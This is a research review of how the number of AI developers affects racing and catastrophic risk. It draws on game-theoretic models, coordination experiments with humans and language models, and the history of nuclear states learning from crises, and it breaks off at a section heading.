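*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among several AI labs, using illustrative numbers. The race covers a *takeoff period*, which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A lab that uses a larger share finishes the takeoff period sooner but has less time to learn how to make its systems safe. A catastrophe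 at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

The model depends on a comparison that each lab makes before accepting another month of delay. Let *V* be the reduction in hazard when every lab delays by one month. Hazard here is cumulative, so a hazard of 0.12 means about an 11% probability of catastrophe. In the main version of the model, each of *N* labs produces one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so a lab that delays alone reduces the total by only *V*/*N*.

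Against this, the lab gives up two things. It receives its profits a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, *r*. It also loses some chance of winning a commercial prize, which costs it *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Here *κ* measures how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and (*N* − 1)/*N* is the chance that a rival would otherwise win. The lab is indifferent when

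*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle that a month's delay must clear:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

A common rule delays every lab together, so their odds of winning stay the same and they all benefit from the lower hazard. The hurdle is then only *V* = *r*. In the main example, *r* is 0.25% a month, *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is one half. Without a common rule, the hurdle for three labs is about 8.3% (0.75% from *Nr* and 7.5% from the prize), which is 33 times the hurdle with one.

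Adding a lab raises the hurdle because each lab is then responsible for a smaller share of the hazard and has one more rival from which it could take the prize. The hurdle is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
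| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Gan then chose *κ* so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The three-lab row is therefore an assumption, and the other rows follow from it.

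The gap between the risk from racing and the risk under a common rule is smaller if racing is assumed to be less dangerous. If three racing labs face a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If racing at this speed carries a risk below about 12%, three labs would not choose to race this fast under any value of *κ*. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys were not about a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be more dangerous than AI in general. Still, someone who put the risk of this race at 10% could not use the calibration.

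In the model, a crisis that doubled the hazard every lab perceives would double *V* at each level of research, which has the same effect as halving the hurdle. For three labs, the hurdle would in effect fall from 8.3% to about 4.1%, below the 5.0% for two labs, so the crisis would slow them more than removing one of them would. But the crisis would have to be very frightening, because doubling the hazard in this scenario means raising the perceived probability of catastrophe from 75% to 94%.

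#### What one lab can do alone

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. Smaller cuts by one lab also achieve less than a third of what the same limit would if it applied to all three.

Rivals follow a cautious lab in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but not always in Gan's. When one of *N* labs slows slightly in Gan's model, the others slow too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. For two labs the threshold is zero, so a rival always slows. For three labs the prize must be more than 3 times that value, and for five, more than 15 times. Rivals are therefore less likely to follow a cautious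 lab in a larger group.

This also explains why, in Gan's model, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would not slow the race. The accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, puts no limit on speed and leaves each lab's hurdle the same. Audits might still reduce the danger by making labs devote more computing power to safety. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, but the labs also race harder, using all the remaining 75% for capability research. With the same safety share, a common rule on research would reduce the risk to 4.1%. Making the accord's audits compulsory would not slow the race either, since each lab could still choose its own speed.

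#### Publishing everything

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead by working faster, and the extra hazard from each lab's research would apply to the frontier they all share. Each lab would then face the same hurdle, *r*, as under a common rule, and the race would end without anyone enforcing a limit.

Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short of this. A delay before release gives the publishing lab a head start. Labs may keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can also read what the labs publish. The model also treats catastrophe as loss of control over an AI system, so it does not count what criminals or terrorists might do with the published findings.

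The whole model is limited by its assumption that each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout the takeoff. The labs therefore cannot agree to slow down and return to racing if one cheats, a threat that can sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan also gives all the labs the same resources, so the results are of little use for understanding a new developer far behind the leaders.

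### Does another developer always raise the risk?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from the paper Polborn later wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In its model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in competition but may exceed an unknown limit and cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. This is a weakest-link problem in which the player with the loosest restrictions determines the risk for everyone and also gains a competitive advantage.

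In Polborn's model, catastrophe is most likely with two players. With more players, slightly loosening restrictions is less likely to put a player ahead of all the others, so each gains less by doing it. Each still has as much to lose, because a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others it also kills. In one example, winning is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe, and stronger technology greatly improves a player's chances of winning. Polborn's formula then gives a probability of catastrophe of 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten.

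This holds only if the new players are no more reckless than the existing ones. In Polborn's model, the player that values winning most determines the equilibrium for everyone, and any new entrant might be that player. If one of the five players valued the prize twice as highly as before, the probability of catastrophe would be 48%, higher than with two of the original players. The players must also settle on the safest equilibrium, because everyone taking the greatest possible risk is always an equilibrium too.

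Polborn and Gan disagree less than their headline results suggest. Gan also considers a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, so that a new lab makes the industry more dangerous but does not reduce anyone else's responsibility. There, as in Polborn's model, the benefit of breaking ranks depends on the number of players through the same expression,

(*N* − 1)*R* / (*N*(*N* + *R*)),

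where *R* is the value of the prize divided by what a player keeps if it survives without winning. This is largest when *N* is close to 1 + √(1 + *R*). Polborn assumes that *R* is no more than 1, on the grounds that almost nobody would accept an even gamble between a prize and catastrophe, and so finds that two players are worst. Gan sets *R* at 3, and the temptation is greatest with three labs. If *R* were 15, it would be greatest with five. Polborn's assumption is reasonable for a person weighing their own life. A company might well see a prize worth many times the rest of its business.

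Adding developers can raise total risk even when each one becomes more careful. Gan finds that, with a fixed hazard per lab, total risk rises with each lab added from one to five, although research shares can fall.

| Model | Effect of another developer on risk | Main exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually raises it | Lowers it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners |
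| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Raises it | A cautious public developer can improve outcomes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Not modelled, since there are always two firms | |
| Gan | Raises it in the cases calculated, up to five labs | With a fixed hazard per lab, each lab may slow down |
| Polborn | Lowers it beyond two | The new developer must be no more reckless than the others |

Another developer raises the risk when it divides a fixed pool of resources, adds a separate source of danger, or wants to win more than the existing developers do. It can lower the risk when it makes small gains in speed less useful, or when it is a public project that puts safety first. UChicago Harris says such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious.

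In Polborn's model, the most reckless player determines the equilibrium, so a crisis that frightened every other player would leave the risk unchanged. In Gan's model, one frightened lab does reduce the danger, though by much less than a common rule would.

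## Laboratory experiments on cooperation in larger groups

Several models of competing developers, including Fudenberg and Koh's, have more than one equilibrium. Theory alone does not show which one people will reach, or whether a large group is less likely than a small one to reach the good equilibrium. Economists have studied both questions by paying volunteers to play simplified games.

### Weakest-link games

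*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiment. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and then learned the lowest effort anyone had chosen. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

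Nobody can gain in this game by being less careful than the rest, so free riding does not explain why the large groups failed. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber 2006) reports that the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups of 14 to 16 players after the third round, while 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached 7. The paper also collects results from later versions of the game.

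| Players in group | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 in round five | Someone chose 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the decline happens between two players and six, although some rows contain very few groups.

A simple calculation helps to explain this. Suppose players consider only efforts of 7 and 1. Choosing 1 pays 70 cents for certain, while choosing 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else does the same and 10 cents otherwise. A player who cares about average earnings should choose 7 only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will. In a pair, the other player needs to be 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 15, if players choose independently, each of the other 14 needs to be about 95% likely to do so, because 0.95¹⁴ is roughly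 one half. A player in a large group can therefore think each of the others is quite likely to choose 7 and still be right to choose 1.

In some sessions, the experimenters temporarily removed the cost of effort. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that 84% of players then chose an effort of 7 at once, and 96% did so by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84% of players fell to an effort of 1 within five rounds. If this carries over to AI, safety practices that developers adopt while customers or regulators are alarmed may disappear once they become expensive again.

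Even the larger groups in these experiments may be too small to show the full effect of size. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2023) used a game about bank runs, in which leaving money in the bank pays best if enough others do the same. When leaving it there was risky enough, groups larger than ten always settled on the worse outcome, and the behaviour of groups of ten did not predict this. Some smaller groups used random public announcements to coordinate their choices, but the larger groups never did. An AI accident would carry real information about danger, so it might work better as a signal than a random announcement.

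### Ways in which large groups succeeded

Weber was puzzled that large firms and communities often coordinate well even though large laboratory groups do not. He suspected that successful groups usually start small, and tested this with students in groups of 12. In five control sessions, all 12 played from the beginning, and no group ended above the lowest effort. In the growth sessions, two students played first and the others joined on a schedule that everyone knew, until all 12 were playing.

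The result depended on what the newcomers knew. In some sessions they sat in the room and saw the lowest effort in every round before they joined. Several of these groups stayed above an effort of 1 after growing to 12, and the most successful stayed at 7. In other sessions the newcomers joined without knowing the earlier results, and none of these groups stayed above 1. Weber attributes this to the uncertainty that uninformed newcomers create for everyone, including players who have cooperated for many rounds.

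This suggests starting an agreement on AI with a few developers, adding others slowly, and showing each new member that the existing ones have kept their word. But Weber's students could not affect the group while they waited to join, whereas a developer waiting to join an AI agreement would still be building AI and could cause a disaster before it joined. Growing an agreement slowly therefore works best if developers outside it cannot yet do much damage.

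Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016), in *Efficient coordination in weakest link games*, instead let players choose whom they played with. Groups then reached the best outcome, and total earnings were about 50% higher than in games without this choice. Players who chose high efforts excluded those who chose low ones, who then responded by raising their efforts. In an earlier version of the paper, Riedl and colleagues report that this worked in both medium-sized and large groups. It also worked when exclusion caused the excluded player no material loss, which suggests that disapproval can be effective too.

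Exclusion in such a game gives careless players a reason to change and protects careful players from them in the meantime. With AI, it would probably provide only the incentive if the danger is a runaway system or a dangerous open-weight model. Other developers could deny a careless firm access to shared research, customers or chips, but that would not protect them from a catastrophe the firm caused. Exclusion would protect them better against smaller dangers, such as a flaw in a component that they could stop using.

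Groups can also form voluntarily. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave a group and let groups merge, in a game that rewarded large groups if everyone made an effort. Large, successful groups formed in most of the experiment's communities. They usually grew from a small group that set a norm of high effort, which players who doubted it at first later accepted. Agreements on AI would need a similar advantage to attract members. If a developer's profits fall when it joins and do not recover as others join, it has less reason to join than the players in the experiment had.

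Close relationships also help. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, found that groups whose members felt closer to one another were more likely to reach the better outcomes in weakest-link games, and a preregistered replication supported this. Closer groups did better mainly because members expected more of each other, rather than because they cared more about each other's earnings. This fits Vermeer's view that the biologists at Asilomar succeeded partly because they belonged to a small community with shared norms. Companies in rival countries would probably start with much lower expectations of each other.

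### Games with a shared catastrophe

The worst result in weakest-link games is a small payment, but in other experiments a group can lose nearly everything. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, gave each student in a six-person group €40. Over ten rounds, the group had to contribute €120 in total, or €20 each on average. If it fell short, a computer lottery determined whether its members lost the money they had kept.

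When the chance of loss was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. When it was 50%, one of ten did, and when it was 10%, none did. Giving nothing was reasonable at 10%, because it left a player with €36 on average, compared with €20 for someone who paid a fair share. At 90%, giving nothing left an average of €4 if the group failed, and half the groups still narrowly missed the target. Fear of a shared loss therefore helped a great deal when the loss was nearly certain, but it did not guarantee success even in groups of six.

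*Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which groups of ten students could avoid a catastrophe by contributing enough money. Cooperation was very likely to succeed when the players knew exactly how much was enough. It remained strong when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but collapsed when they were unsure how much they needed to contribute. Each player was then less sure that their own contribution would make the difference, and had more reason to keep the money.

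AI developers are more like the groups that did not know the threshold, since nobody knows at what capability a system becomes uncontrollable. An accident could help by narrowing the range of plausible thresholds, even if developers learned nothing new from it about how bad a catastrophe would be. Neither experiment varied group size, so they show how the kind of danger affects cooperation but not how the number of actors does.

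### AI races with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers from an online recruitment site and told them they represented rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied companies shared it.

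Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk. A setback wiped out all earnings from the race, and only winners could suffer one. A winner who had always played unsafe faced the maximum chance of a setback, and a winner who had done so half the time faced half that chance. The researchers assigned each pair to a group with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment.

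The researchers had registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the data did not support it. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The lack of difference between the groups is surprising because, in the researchers' own model, starting safely and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium at 90%, while at 60% players do better by starting unsafely. Models such as Fudenberg and Koh's also predict that behaviour changes when perceived danger passes a cutoff.

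Players chose unsafe development somewhat more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10%. But the researchers added this group later, after seeing how people behaved in the other groups, and recruited it from a different mix of countries. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for players' backgrounds and willingness to gamble.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. When both players had just played safe, a player who was one step further behind had about one-third higher odds of choosing unsafe development. This difference was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, there was weak evidence of the opposite pattern, with leaders more likely to play unsafe again.

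The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. When neither player was unusually far ahead, a player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if the rival had just chosen it. This does not prove that one unsafe choice caused another, because the same features of the race may have influenced both players. If players were copying their rivals, a single careless developer could undo what others had learned, but a careful one could also encourage caution.

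### AI races with language models

Volunteers played these races only in pairs. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote the paper. Seven models played in pairs, and two of them, both small OpenAI models, also played in groups of three, four and five.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
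|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% unsafe | 21.9% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% unsafe | 84.0% unsafe |

Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the difference between the two models was much larger than any difference between group sizes. The experiment had only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. Adding a player also changed the payments and lengthened the instructions, and there were no matching two-player races for comparison. The results therefore neither support nor contradict the claim that more developers make a race more dangerous.

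It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven models. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time and expected earnings only 17% of the time. In pairs, the seven models' rates of choosing unsafe development over the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people. Instructions that described a company's executive as more or less willing to take risks changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points in every model tested this way. A developer's instructions to its own AI system are unlikely to resemble those in the experiment, so these rates cannot be used to forecast how real companies would behave.

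### From volunteers to firms and states

Most players in these games were students or online volunteers. Van Huyck's students could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, and Fernández Domingos and Han paid a bonus of at most £5. Larger payments might make people think harder, but they would not remove the problem in van Huyck's game. If every payment were a million times larger, a player who cared about average earnings would still need an even chance that everyone else would choose 7 before choosing it too. Someone who feared large losses would need better odds, and so would be more likely to choose 1.

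Unlike the players, firms and governments can talk, sign contracts, inspect each other and punish cheating. Talking alone may not be enough, since Weber cites experiments in which large groups still struggled after communicating. Some actors are also far more powerful than others, and a government can order the firms in its territory to comply. The failure of large groups in the laboratory is therefore a poor forecast of what an organised industry would do.

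But van Huyck's game was easier than an AI race in one important way, because players could not gain by abandoning cooperation while the others kept to it. AI developers face both the uncertainty that made cooperation fail in his large groups and the temptation to get ahead of the others. The experiments are therefore good evidence that unaided cooperation gets harder as groups grow, but they give little indication of how much harder it would be for developers.

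None of these experiments includes a disaster partway through and measures which players change their behavior afterward. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, the computer decides only after the last round whether the winner suffers a setback, so players have no chance to respond. Milinski's players also learned only at the end whether they would lose their money.

The nearest laboratory substitute for a crisis is a bad round in a weakest-link game, which costs everyone money and is followed by another chance. Players learned from such rounds. In van Huyck's large groups, those who had chosen high efforts reduced them, because they had seen that someone else's low effort would waste theirs. In the experiment by Riedl and colleagues, players who had chosen low efforts raised them after the others excluded them. A crisis among many AI developers might likewise teach the careful ones to stop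 being careful if the careless ones faced no consequences.

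## How the nuclear states learned, and why there are only nine

Governments with nuclear weapons have faced far higher stakes than laboratory volunteers, and historians can check whether a frightening crisis changed how those governments behaved. Their record is also the main evidence for the first two steps of the argument, that restraint followed crises and that only a few governments had to learn from them.

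### What the two superpowers learned

Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, finds that the United States and the Soviet Union learned to different degrees in five areas: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the difficulty of keeping control of them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the make-up of the forces each side kept for deterrence. Scholars of the subject also distinguish *simple* learning, in which a government finds a better means to the same end, from *complex* learning, in which it reconsiders the end itself.

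Both governments knew from Hiroshima and their own tests how destructive the weapons were, but people still drew opposite conclusions from this. Nye quotes two Soviet officers from 1965. General Talenskii called it a dangerous illusion to think that nuclear war could still serve political aims, while Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament".

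The Cuban crisis almost immediately changed how the superpowers handled the problem of control. Urgent messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken 11 hours to arrive, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022), so the two governments set up the hotline. They took a decade or so to reverse their policies on the spread of the bomb. In the 1950s the United States exported civilian nuclear technology as a form of diplomacy, and the Soviet Union gave China technical help towards a bomb. By 1968 the two had drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together, which is probably the clearest case of complex learning in their relationship.

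The United States and the Soviet Union did less about the arms race. From 1972 they signed treaties limiting missiles and missile defences, but Carl Robichaud, who has long funded work on nuclear security, writes in the magazine Asterisk that they were still targeting each other with 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended. In designing their forces, the Americans sometimes learned by watching the Soviets. Nye reports that the US Air Force decided it might be safe enough to keep train-mounted missiles parked at their bases after it saw the Soviet Union do so. That lesson didn't require a crisis, but it was about running nuclear forces rather than restraining them.

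The superpowers seem to have changed most where a danger threatened both and neither had to give up an advantage to reduce it. A hotline doesn't help either side win, and the NPT mostly restricts third countries. If AI developers learn the same way, a serious accident would lead them to share warnings and tighten security well before it led them to limit their own models.

### New nuclear states and their own crises

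The evidence suggests that leaders mostly did not learn from other countries' crises. If they had, every later nuclear state could have learned as much from the Cuban crisis as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, Horowitz (2009) used statistical models and case studies to examine military disputes between states. He found that a state that has recently acquired nuclear weapons is significantly more likely to answer a military challenge with one of its own, and that its own challenges are more likely to meet a military response. Both effects reverse as the years pass. If new nuclear states had learned from the experience of older ones, they would presumably have avoided this dangerous early period.

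Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, attributes the pattern to fear, arguing that leaders who use the bomb to try to change borders or alliances stop only after they have personally expected nuclear war within hours or days. Psychologists have found that people who look at frightening images, such as snakes, take fewer risks in later choices. The effect is slight when people believe they have no control over what frightens them, but Cohen expects leaders in a nuclear crisis to believe they have some. To test the idea, he compares each leader's foreign policy before and after such a scare.

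From 1959 the Soviet Union could reliably hit the United States with nuclear missiles. Khrushchev pressed his claims over West Berlin and then sent missiles to Cuba. Cohen finds no sign that he feared imminent nuclear war until Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962. Khrushchev told his colleagues, "We started out and then got afraid." After the crisis, he accepted the situation in West Berlin that he had called intolerable, and he never tried to put missiles back in Cuba.

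China tested its first bomb in 1964. In March 1969 its troops ambushed Soviet soldiers on Zhenbao, a disputed border island, and Mao Zedong came to expect a nuclear strike in return. He moved the leadership out of Beijing and had residents dig tunnels. That October, he feared that the aircraft bringing a Soviet delegation for talks might be part of an attack, and China put its missile forces on their highest alert. No attack came, the two governments agreed on ways to prevent further clashes, and China has not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since.

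Pakistan had nuclear weapons by about 1990. Deaths in the Kashmir conflict rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, and in 1999 Pakistan fought India in the mountains around Kargil. In May 2002, after militants killed 30 people at an Indian army camp and India threatened to invade, President Pervez Musharraf "hardly slept" and feared nuclear war. He then turned to secret diplomacy, and by 2012 deaths in Kashmir had fallen almost to the level of the late 1980s. Cohen's *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017) examines the Soviet case from 1956 to 1962 and the Pakistani case from 1998 to 2002 in depth, and the United States, China and India more briefly.

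Mao could have studied the Cuban crisis, and Musharraf could have studied both earlier crises, but according to Cohen, neither learned much from them. A new nuclear state therefore had to reach the brink itself before it became careful. This is much closer to separate learning than to shared learning.

But fear is hard to measure. Cohen relies on Musharraf's later statements and on Pakistani newspapers, which covered the crisis about eight times as heavily in the last week of May 2002 as they had covered the attack on India's parliament the previous December. The coverage shows that the country was alarmed, but it is weaker evidence of Musharraf's own fear. The United States was also pressing him to rein in the militants after the attacks of September 2001. Cohen concedes that the effects of fear and American pressure are hard to separate, though he points out that Pakistan handed no militants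 over to India. His evidence is strongest for three countries, and he allows that fear may not explain the early behaviour of the United States, Britain and France, and that Israel and South Africa are unclear.

If Cohen is right about control, fear may not be enough to restrain AI developers. An accident might alarm a firm's leaders without slowing them down if they are convinced that their rivals will build a dangerous system whatever they do, because they would have little control over the danger.

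### Different lessons from the same crisis

*The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* (Khan and Jacobs, 2014), which draws on a project with Indian, Pakistani and American experts, gives a less encouraging account of the same years. It distinguishes factual learning, such as what a nuclear explosion does, from inferential learning, such as what a government can achieve by threatening one. India and Pakistan drew different inferences from each crisis.

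After Kargil, Indian officials concluded that they could fight a limited war against a nuclear-armed neighbour, while Pakistani officials concluded that they needed tighter command of their weapons. After the standoff of 2001 and 2002, India believed that mobilising its army had forced Pakistan to change its policy, while Pakistan believed that its own mobilisation and nuclear weapons had deterred India. India then developed Cold Start, a plan for quick conventional attacks, and Pakistan developed short-range nuclear weapons for the battlefield. Khan and Jacobs describe the lessons of 2002 as exaggerated on both sides. Nearly every crisis ended with American intervention, so neither government could be sure what its own actions had achieved.

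They do credit the two countries with five years of effort towards peace, from 2003 until gunmen attacked Mumbai in 2008. But Indian and Pakistani scholars were wary of applying lessons from the Cold War, and the Indians objected that its models did not cover an adversary willing to use terrorist tactics.

Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Learning* reviews a book by Naeem Salik, a retired officer from the organisation that manages Pakistan's arsenal. Salik calls his country's learning simple rather than complex. Pakistan improved its security, export controls and staff screening, but never asked how many weapons its goals required. The review adds that India and Pakistan had assured outsiders they would not repeat the excesses of the Cold War, but then began repeating them on a smaller scale.

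China is the best counterexample to the idea that each state learned only from its own crises. It decided early not to copy the enormous American and Soviet arsenals and kept a small one for decades, which suggests that governments can learn from others' mistakes when the lesson also saves money. The table draws on Cohen, Khan and Jacobs, and Arms Control Wonk for each state's approach and for evidence that fear changed it.

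| State | First weapon | Approach to the bomb | Did a crisis of its own make it more cautious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | All-out competition with the Soviet Union | Probably, after Cuba |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | All-out competition with the United States | Yes, after Cuba |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Relies mainly on missile submarines | Unclear |
| France | 1960 | Relies mainly on missile submarines | Unclear |
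| China | 1964 | Small arsenal for decades, now expanding | Yes, after 1969 |
| Israel | 1967 | Does not admit to having the bomb | Unclear |
| India | 1974 | Waited 24 years between its first and second rounds of tests | Mixed, since it also concluded that limited war was possible |
| Pakistan | About 1990 | Growing arsenal, including battlefield weapons | Yes for several years after 2002 |
| North Korea | 2006, first test | Builds what it can afford | No clear case |

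#### What the statistics add

A post on the political science site Good Authority compares how often states got into military disputes before and after they acquired the bomb, using data up to 2001. The rate fell for China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. It rose for South Africa and the Soviet Union, though the Soviet comparison includes only four years without the bomb. After adjusting for economic size and general trends, the post estimates that a nuclear state has about half a dispute fewer each year, but its author would not put much weight on the figure.

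Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reached a different result by studying pairs of states. Pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs, nor more or less aggressive at lower levels. Low-level conflict was more common where only one state had them, apparently because states widen their interests after getting the bomb. Earlier work had made pairs of nuclear states look some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. In *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing accepted scientific results* (2013), Bell and Miller traced an overestimate of several million times in a 2009 study to a computational error. *Does the bomb really embolden* (2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's data and found that the link between nuclear weapons and aggression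 depended heavily on which pairs they included and on pooling the pairs in one model.

Bell and Miller and Horowitz could both be right, because Bell and Miller studied the effect of having the bomb, while Horowitz studied how that effect changes the longer a state has it. But if specialists cannot agree whether the bomb makes states more aggressive, any finding about how the effect changes with time is fairly uncertain. Cohen's cases are more convincing than the statistics because they include what leaders said and did in the weeks around each crisis.

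### How France and China came to join

France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban and at first stayed out of the NPT. France wanted its own deterrent, and China, then a year from its first test, denounced the ban as a way to preserve the existing powers' monopoly. France moved its tests underground after protests around the Pacific and after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice. Both countries joined the NPT in 1992 and signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, although China has not ratified it.

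France and China could join the NPT in 1992 without giving anything up, because the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had tested before 1967. They also had an interest in keeping the group small. The Cold War was over, inspectors had just found a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and China wanted better relations with the West after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. These circumstances probably mattered more than any fear of nuclear war. Mao's scare of 1969 changed how China behaved towards the Soviet Union, but China kept testing above ground for another 11 years and stayed out of the NPT for 23.

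Latecomers can therefore join a common rule without being frightened into it, but France and China joined only once their own arsenals were secure. An AI developer that is behind may similarly wait to join until it has caught up.

### The people inside each state

The many people who handle a government's nuclear weapons can cause a disaster without any decision by its leader. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) collects accidents and false alarms from the American nuclear forces. During the Cuban crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

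*The Cuban missile crisis at 50* (Nye, 2012) describes similar dangers. On 27 October 1962, just after Soviet forces in Cuba had shot down an American spy plane, an American aircraft taking air samples strayed over Siberia. Nye also writes that Soviet forces on the island had authority to use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion, and that the Americans did not know this.

Even Kennedy's advisers, who saw the same intelligence and sat in the same meetings, drew different lessons from the crisis. When scholars interviewed the surviving advisers in 1987, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled putting the chance of nuclear war at perhaps 1 in 50. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, had put it at about zero and wanted to push the Soviets harder. General Maxwell Taylor, the most senior military officer, thought the United States had let them off too easily. Kennedy had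 told his brother that the risk was between one in three and even. If each adviser had been able to act alone, the crisis might well have ended differently.

Most officials and soldiers in the nuclear states could not act alone. Kennedy could overrule his advisers, and Khrushchev, Mao and Musharraf had similar control over their governments. Technology also strengthened leaders' control. In June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe so that the soldiers guarding them could not set them off without permission. Cohen answers worries like Sagan's, that military routines could cause a nuclear war, by arguing that these routines never have and that they were most dangerous when leaders were already taking risks.

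A few governments had to choose restraint, but far more people had to avoid mistakes. Soldiers did not each need to learn the right lesson from the Cuban missile crisis, because orders and locks on the weapons compensated for any one soldier's failure to learn it. Each AI firm has a chain of command, but no comparable one connects the world's AI developers.

### Why most states never built the bomb

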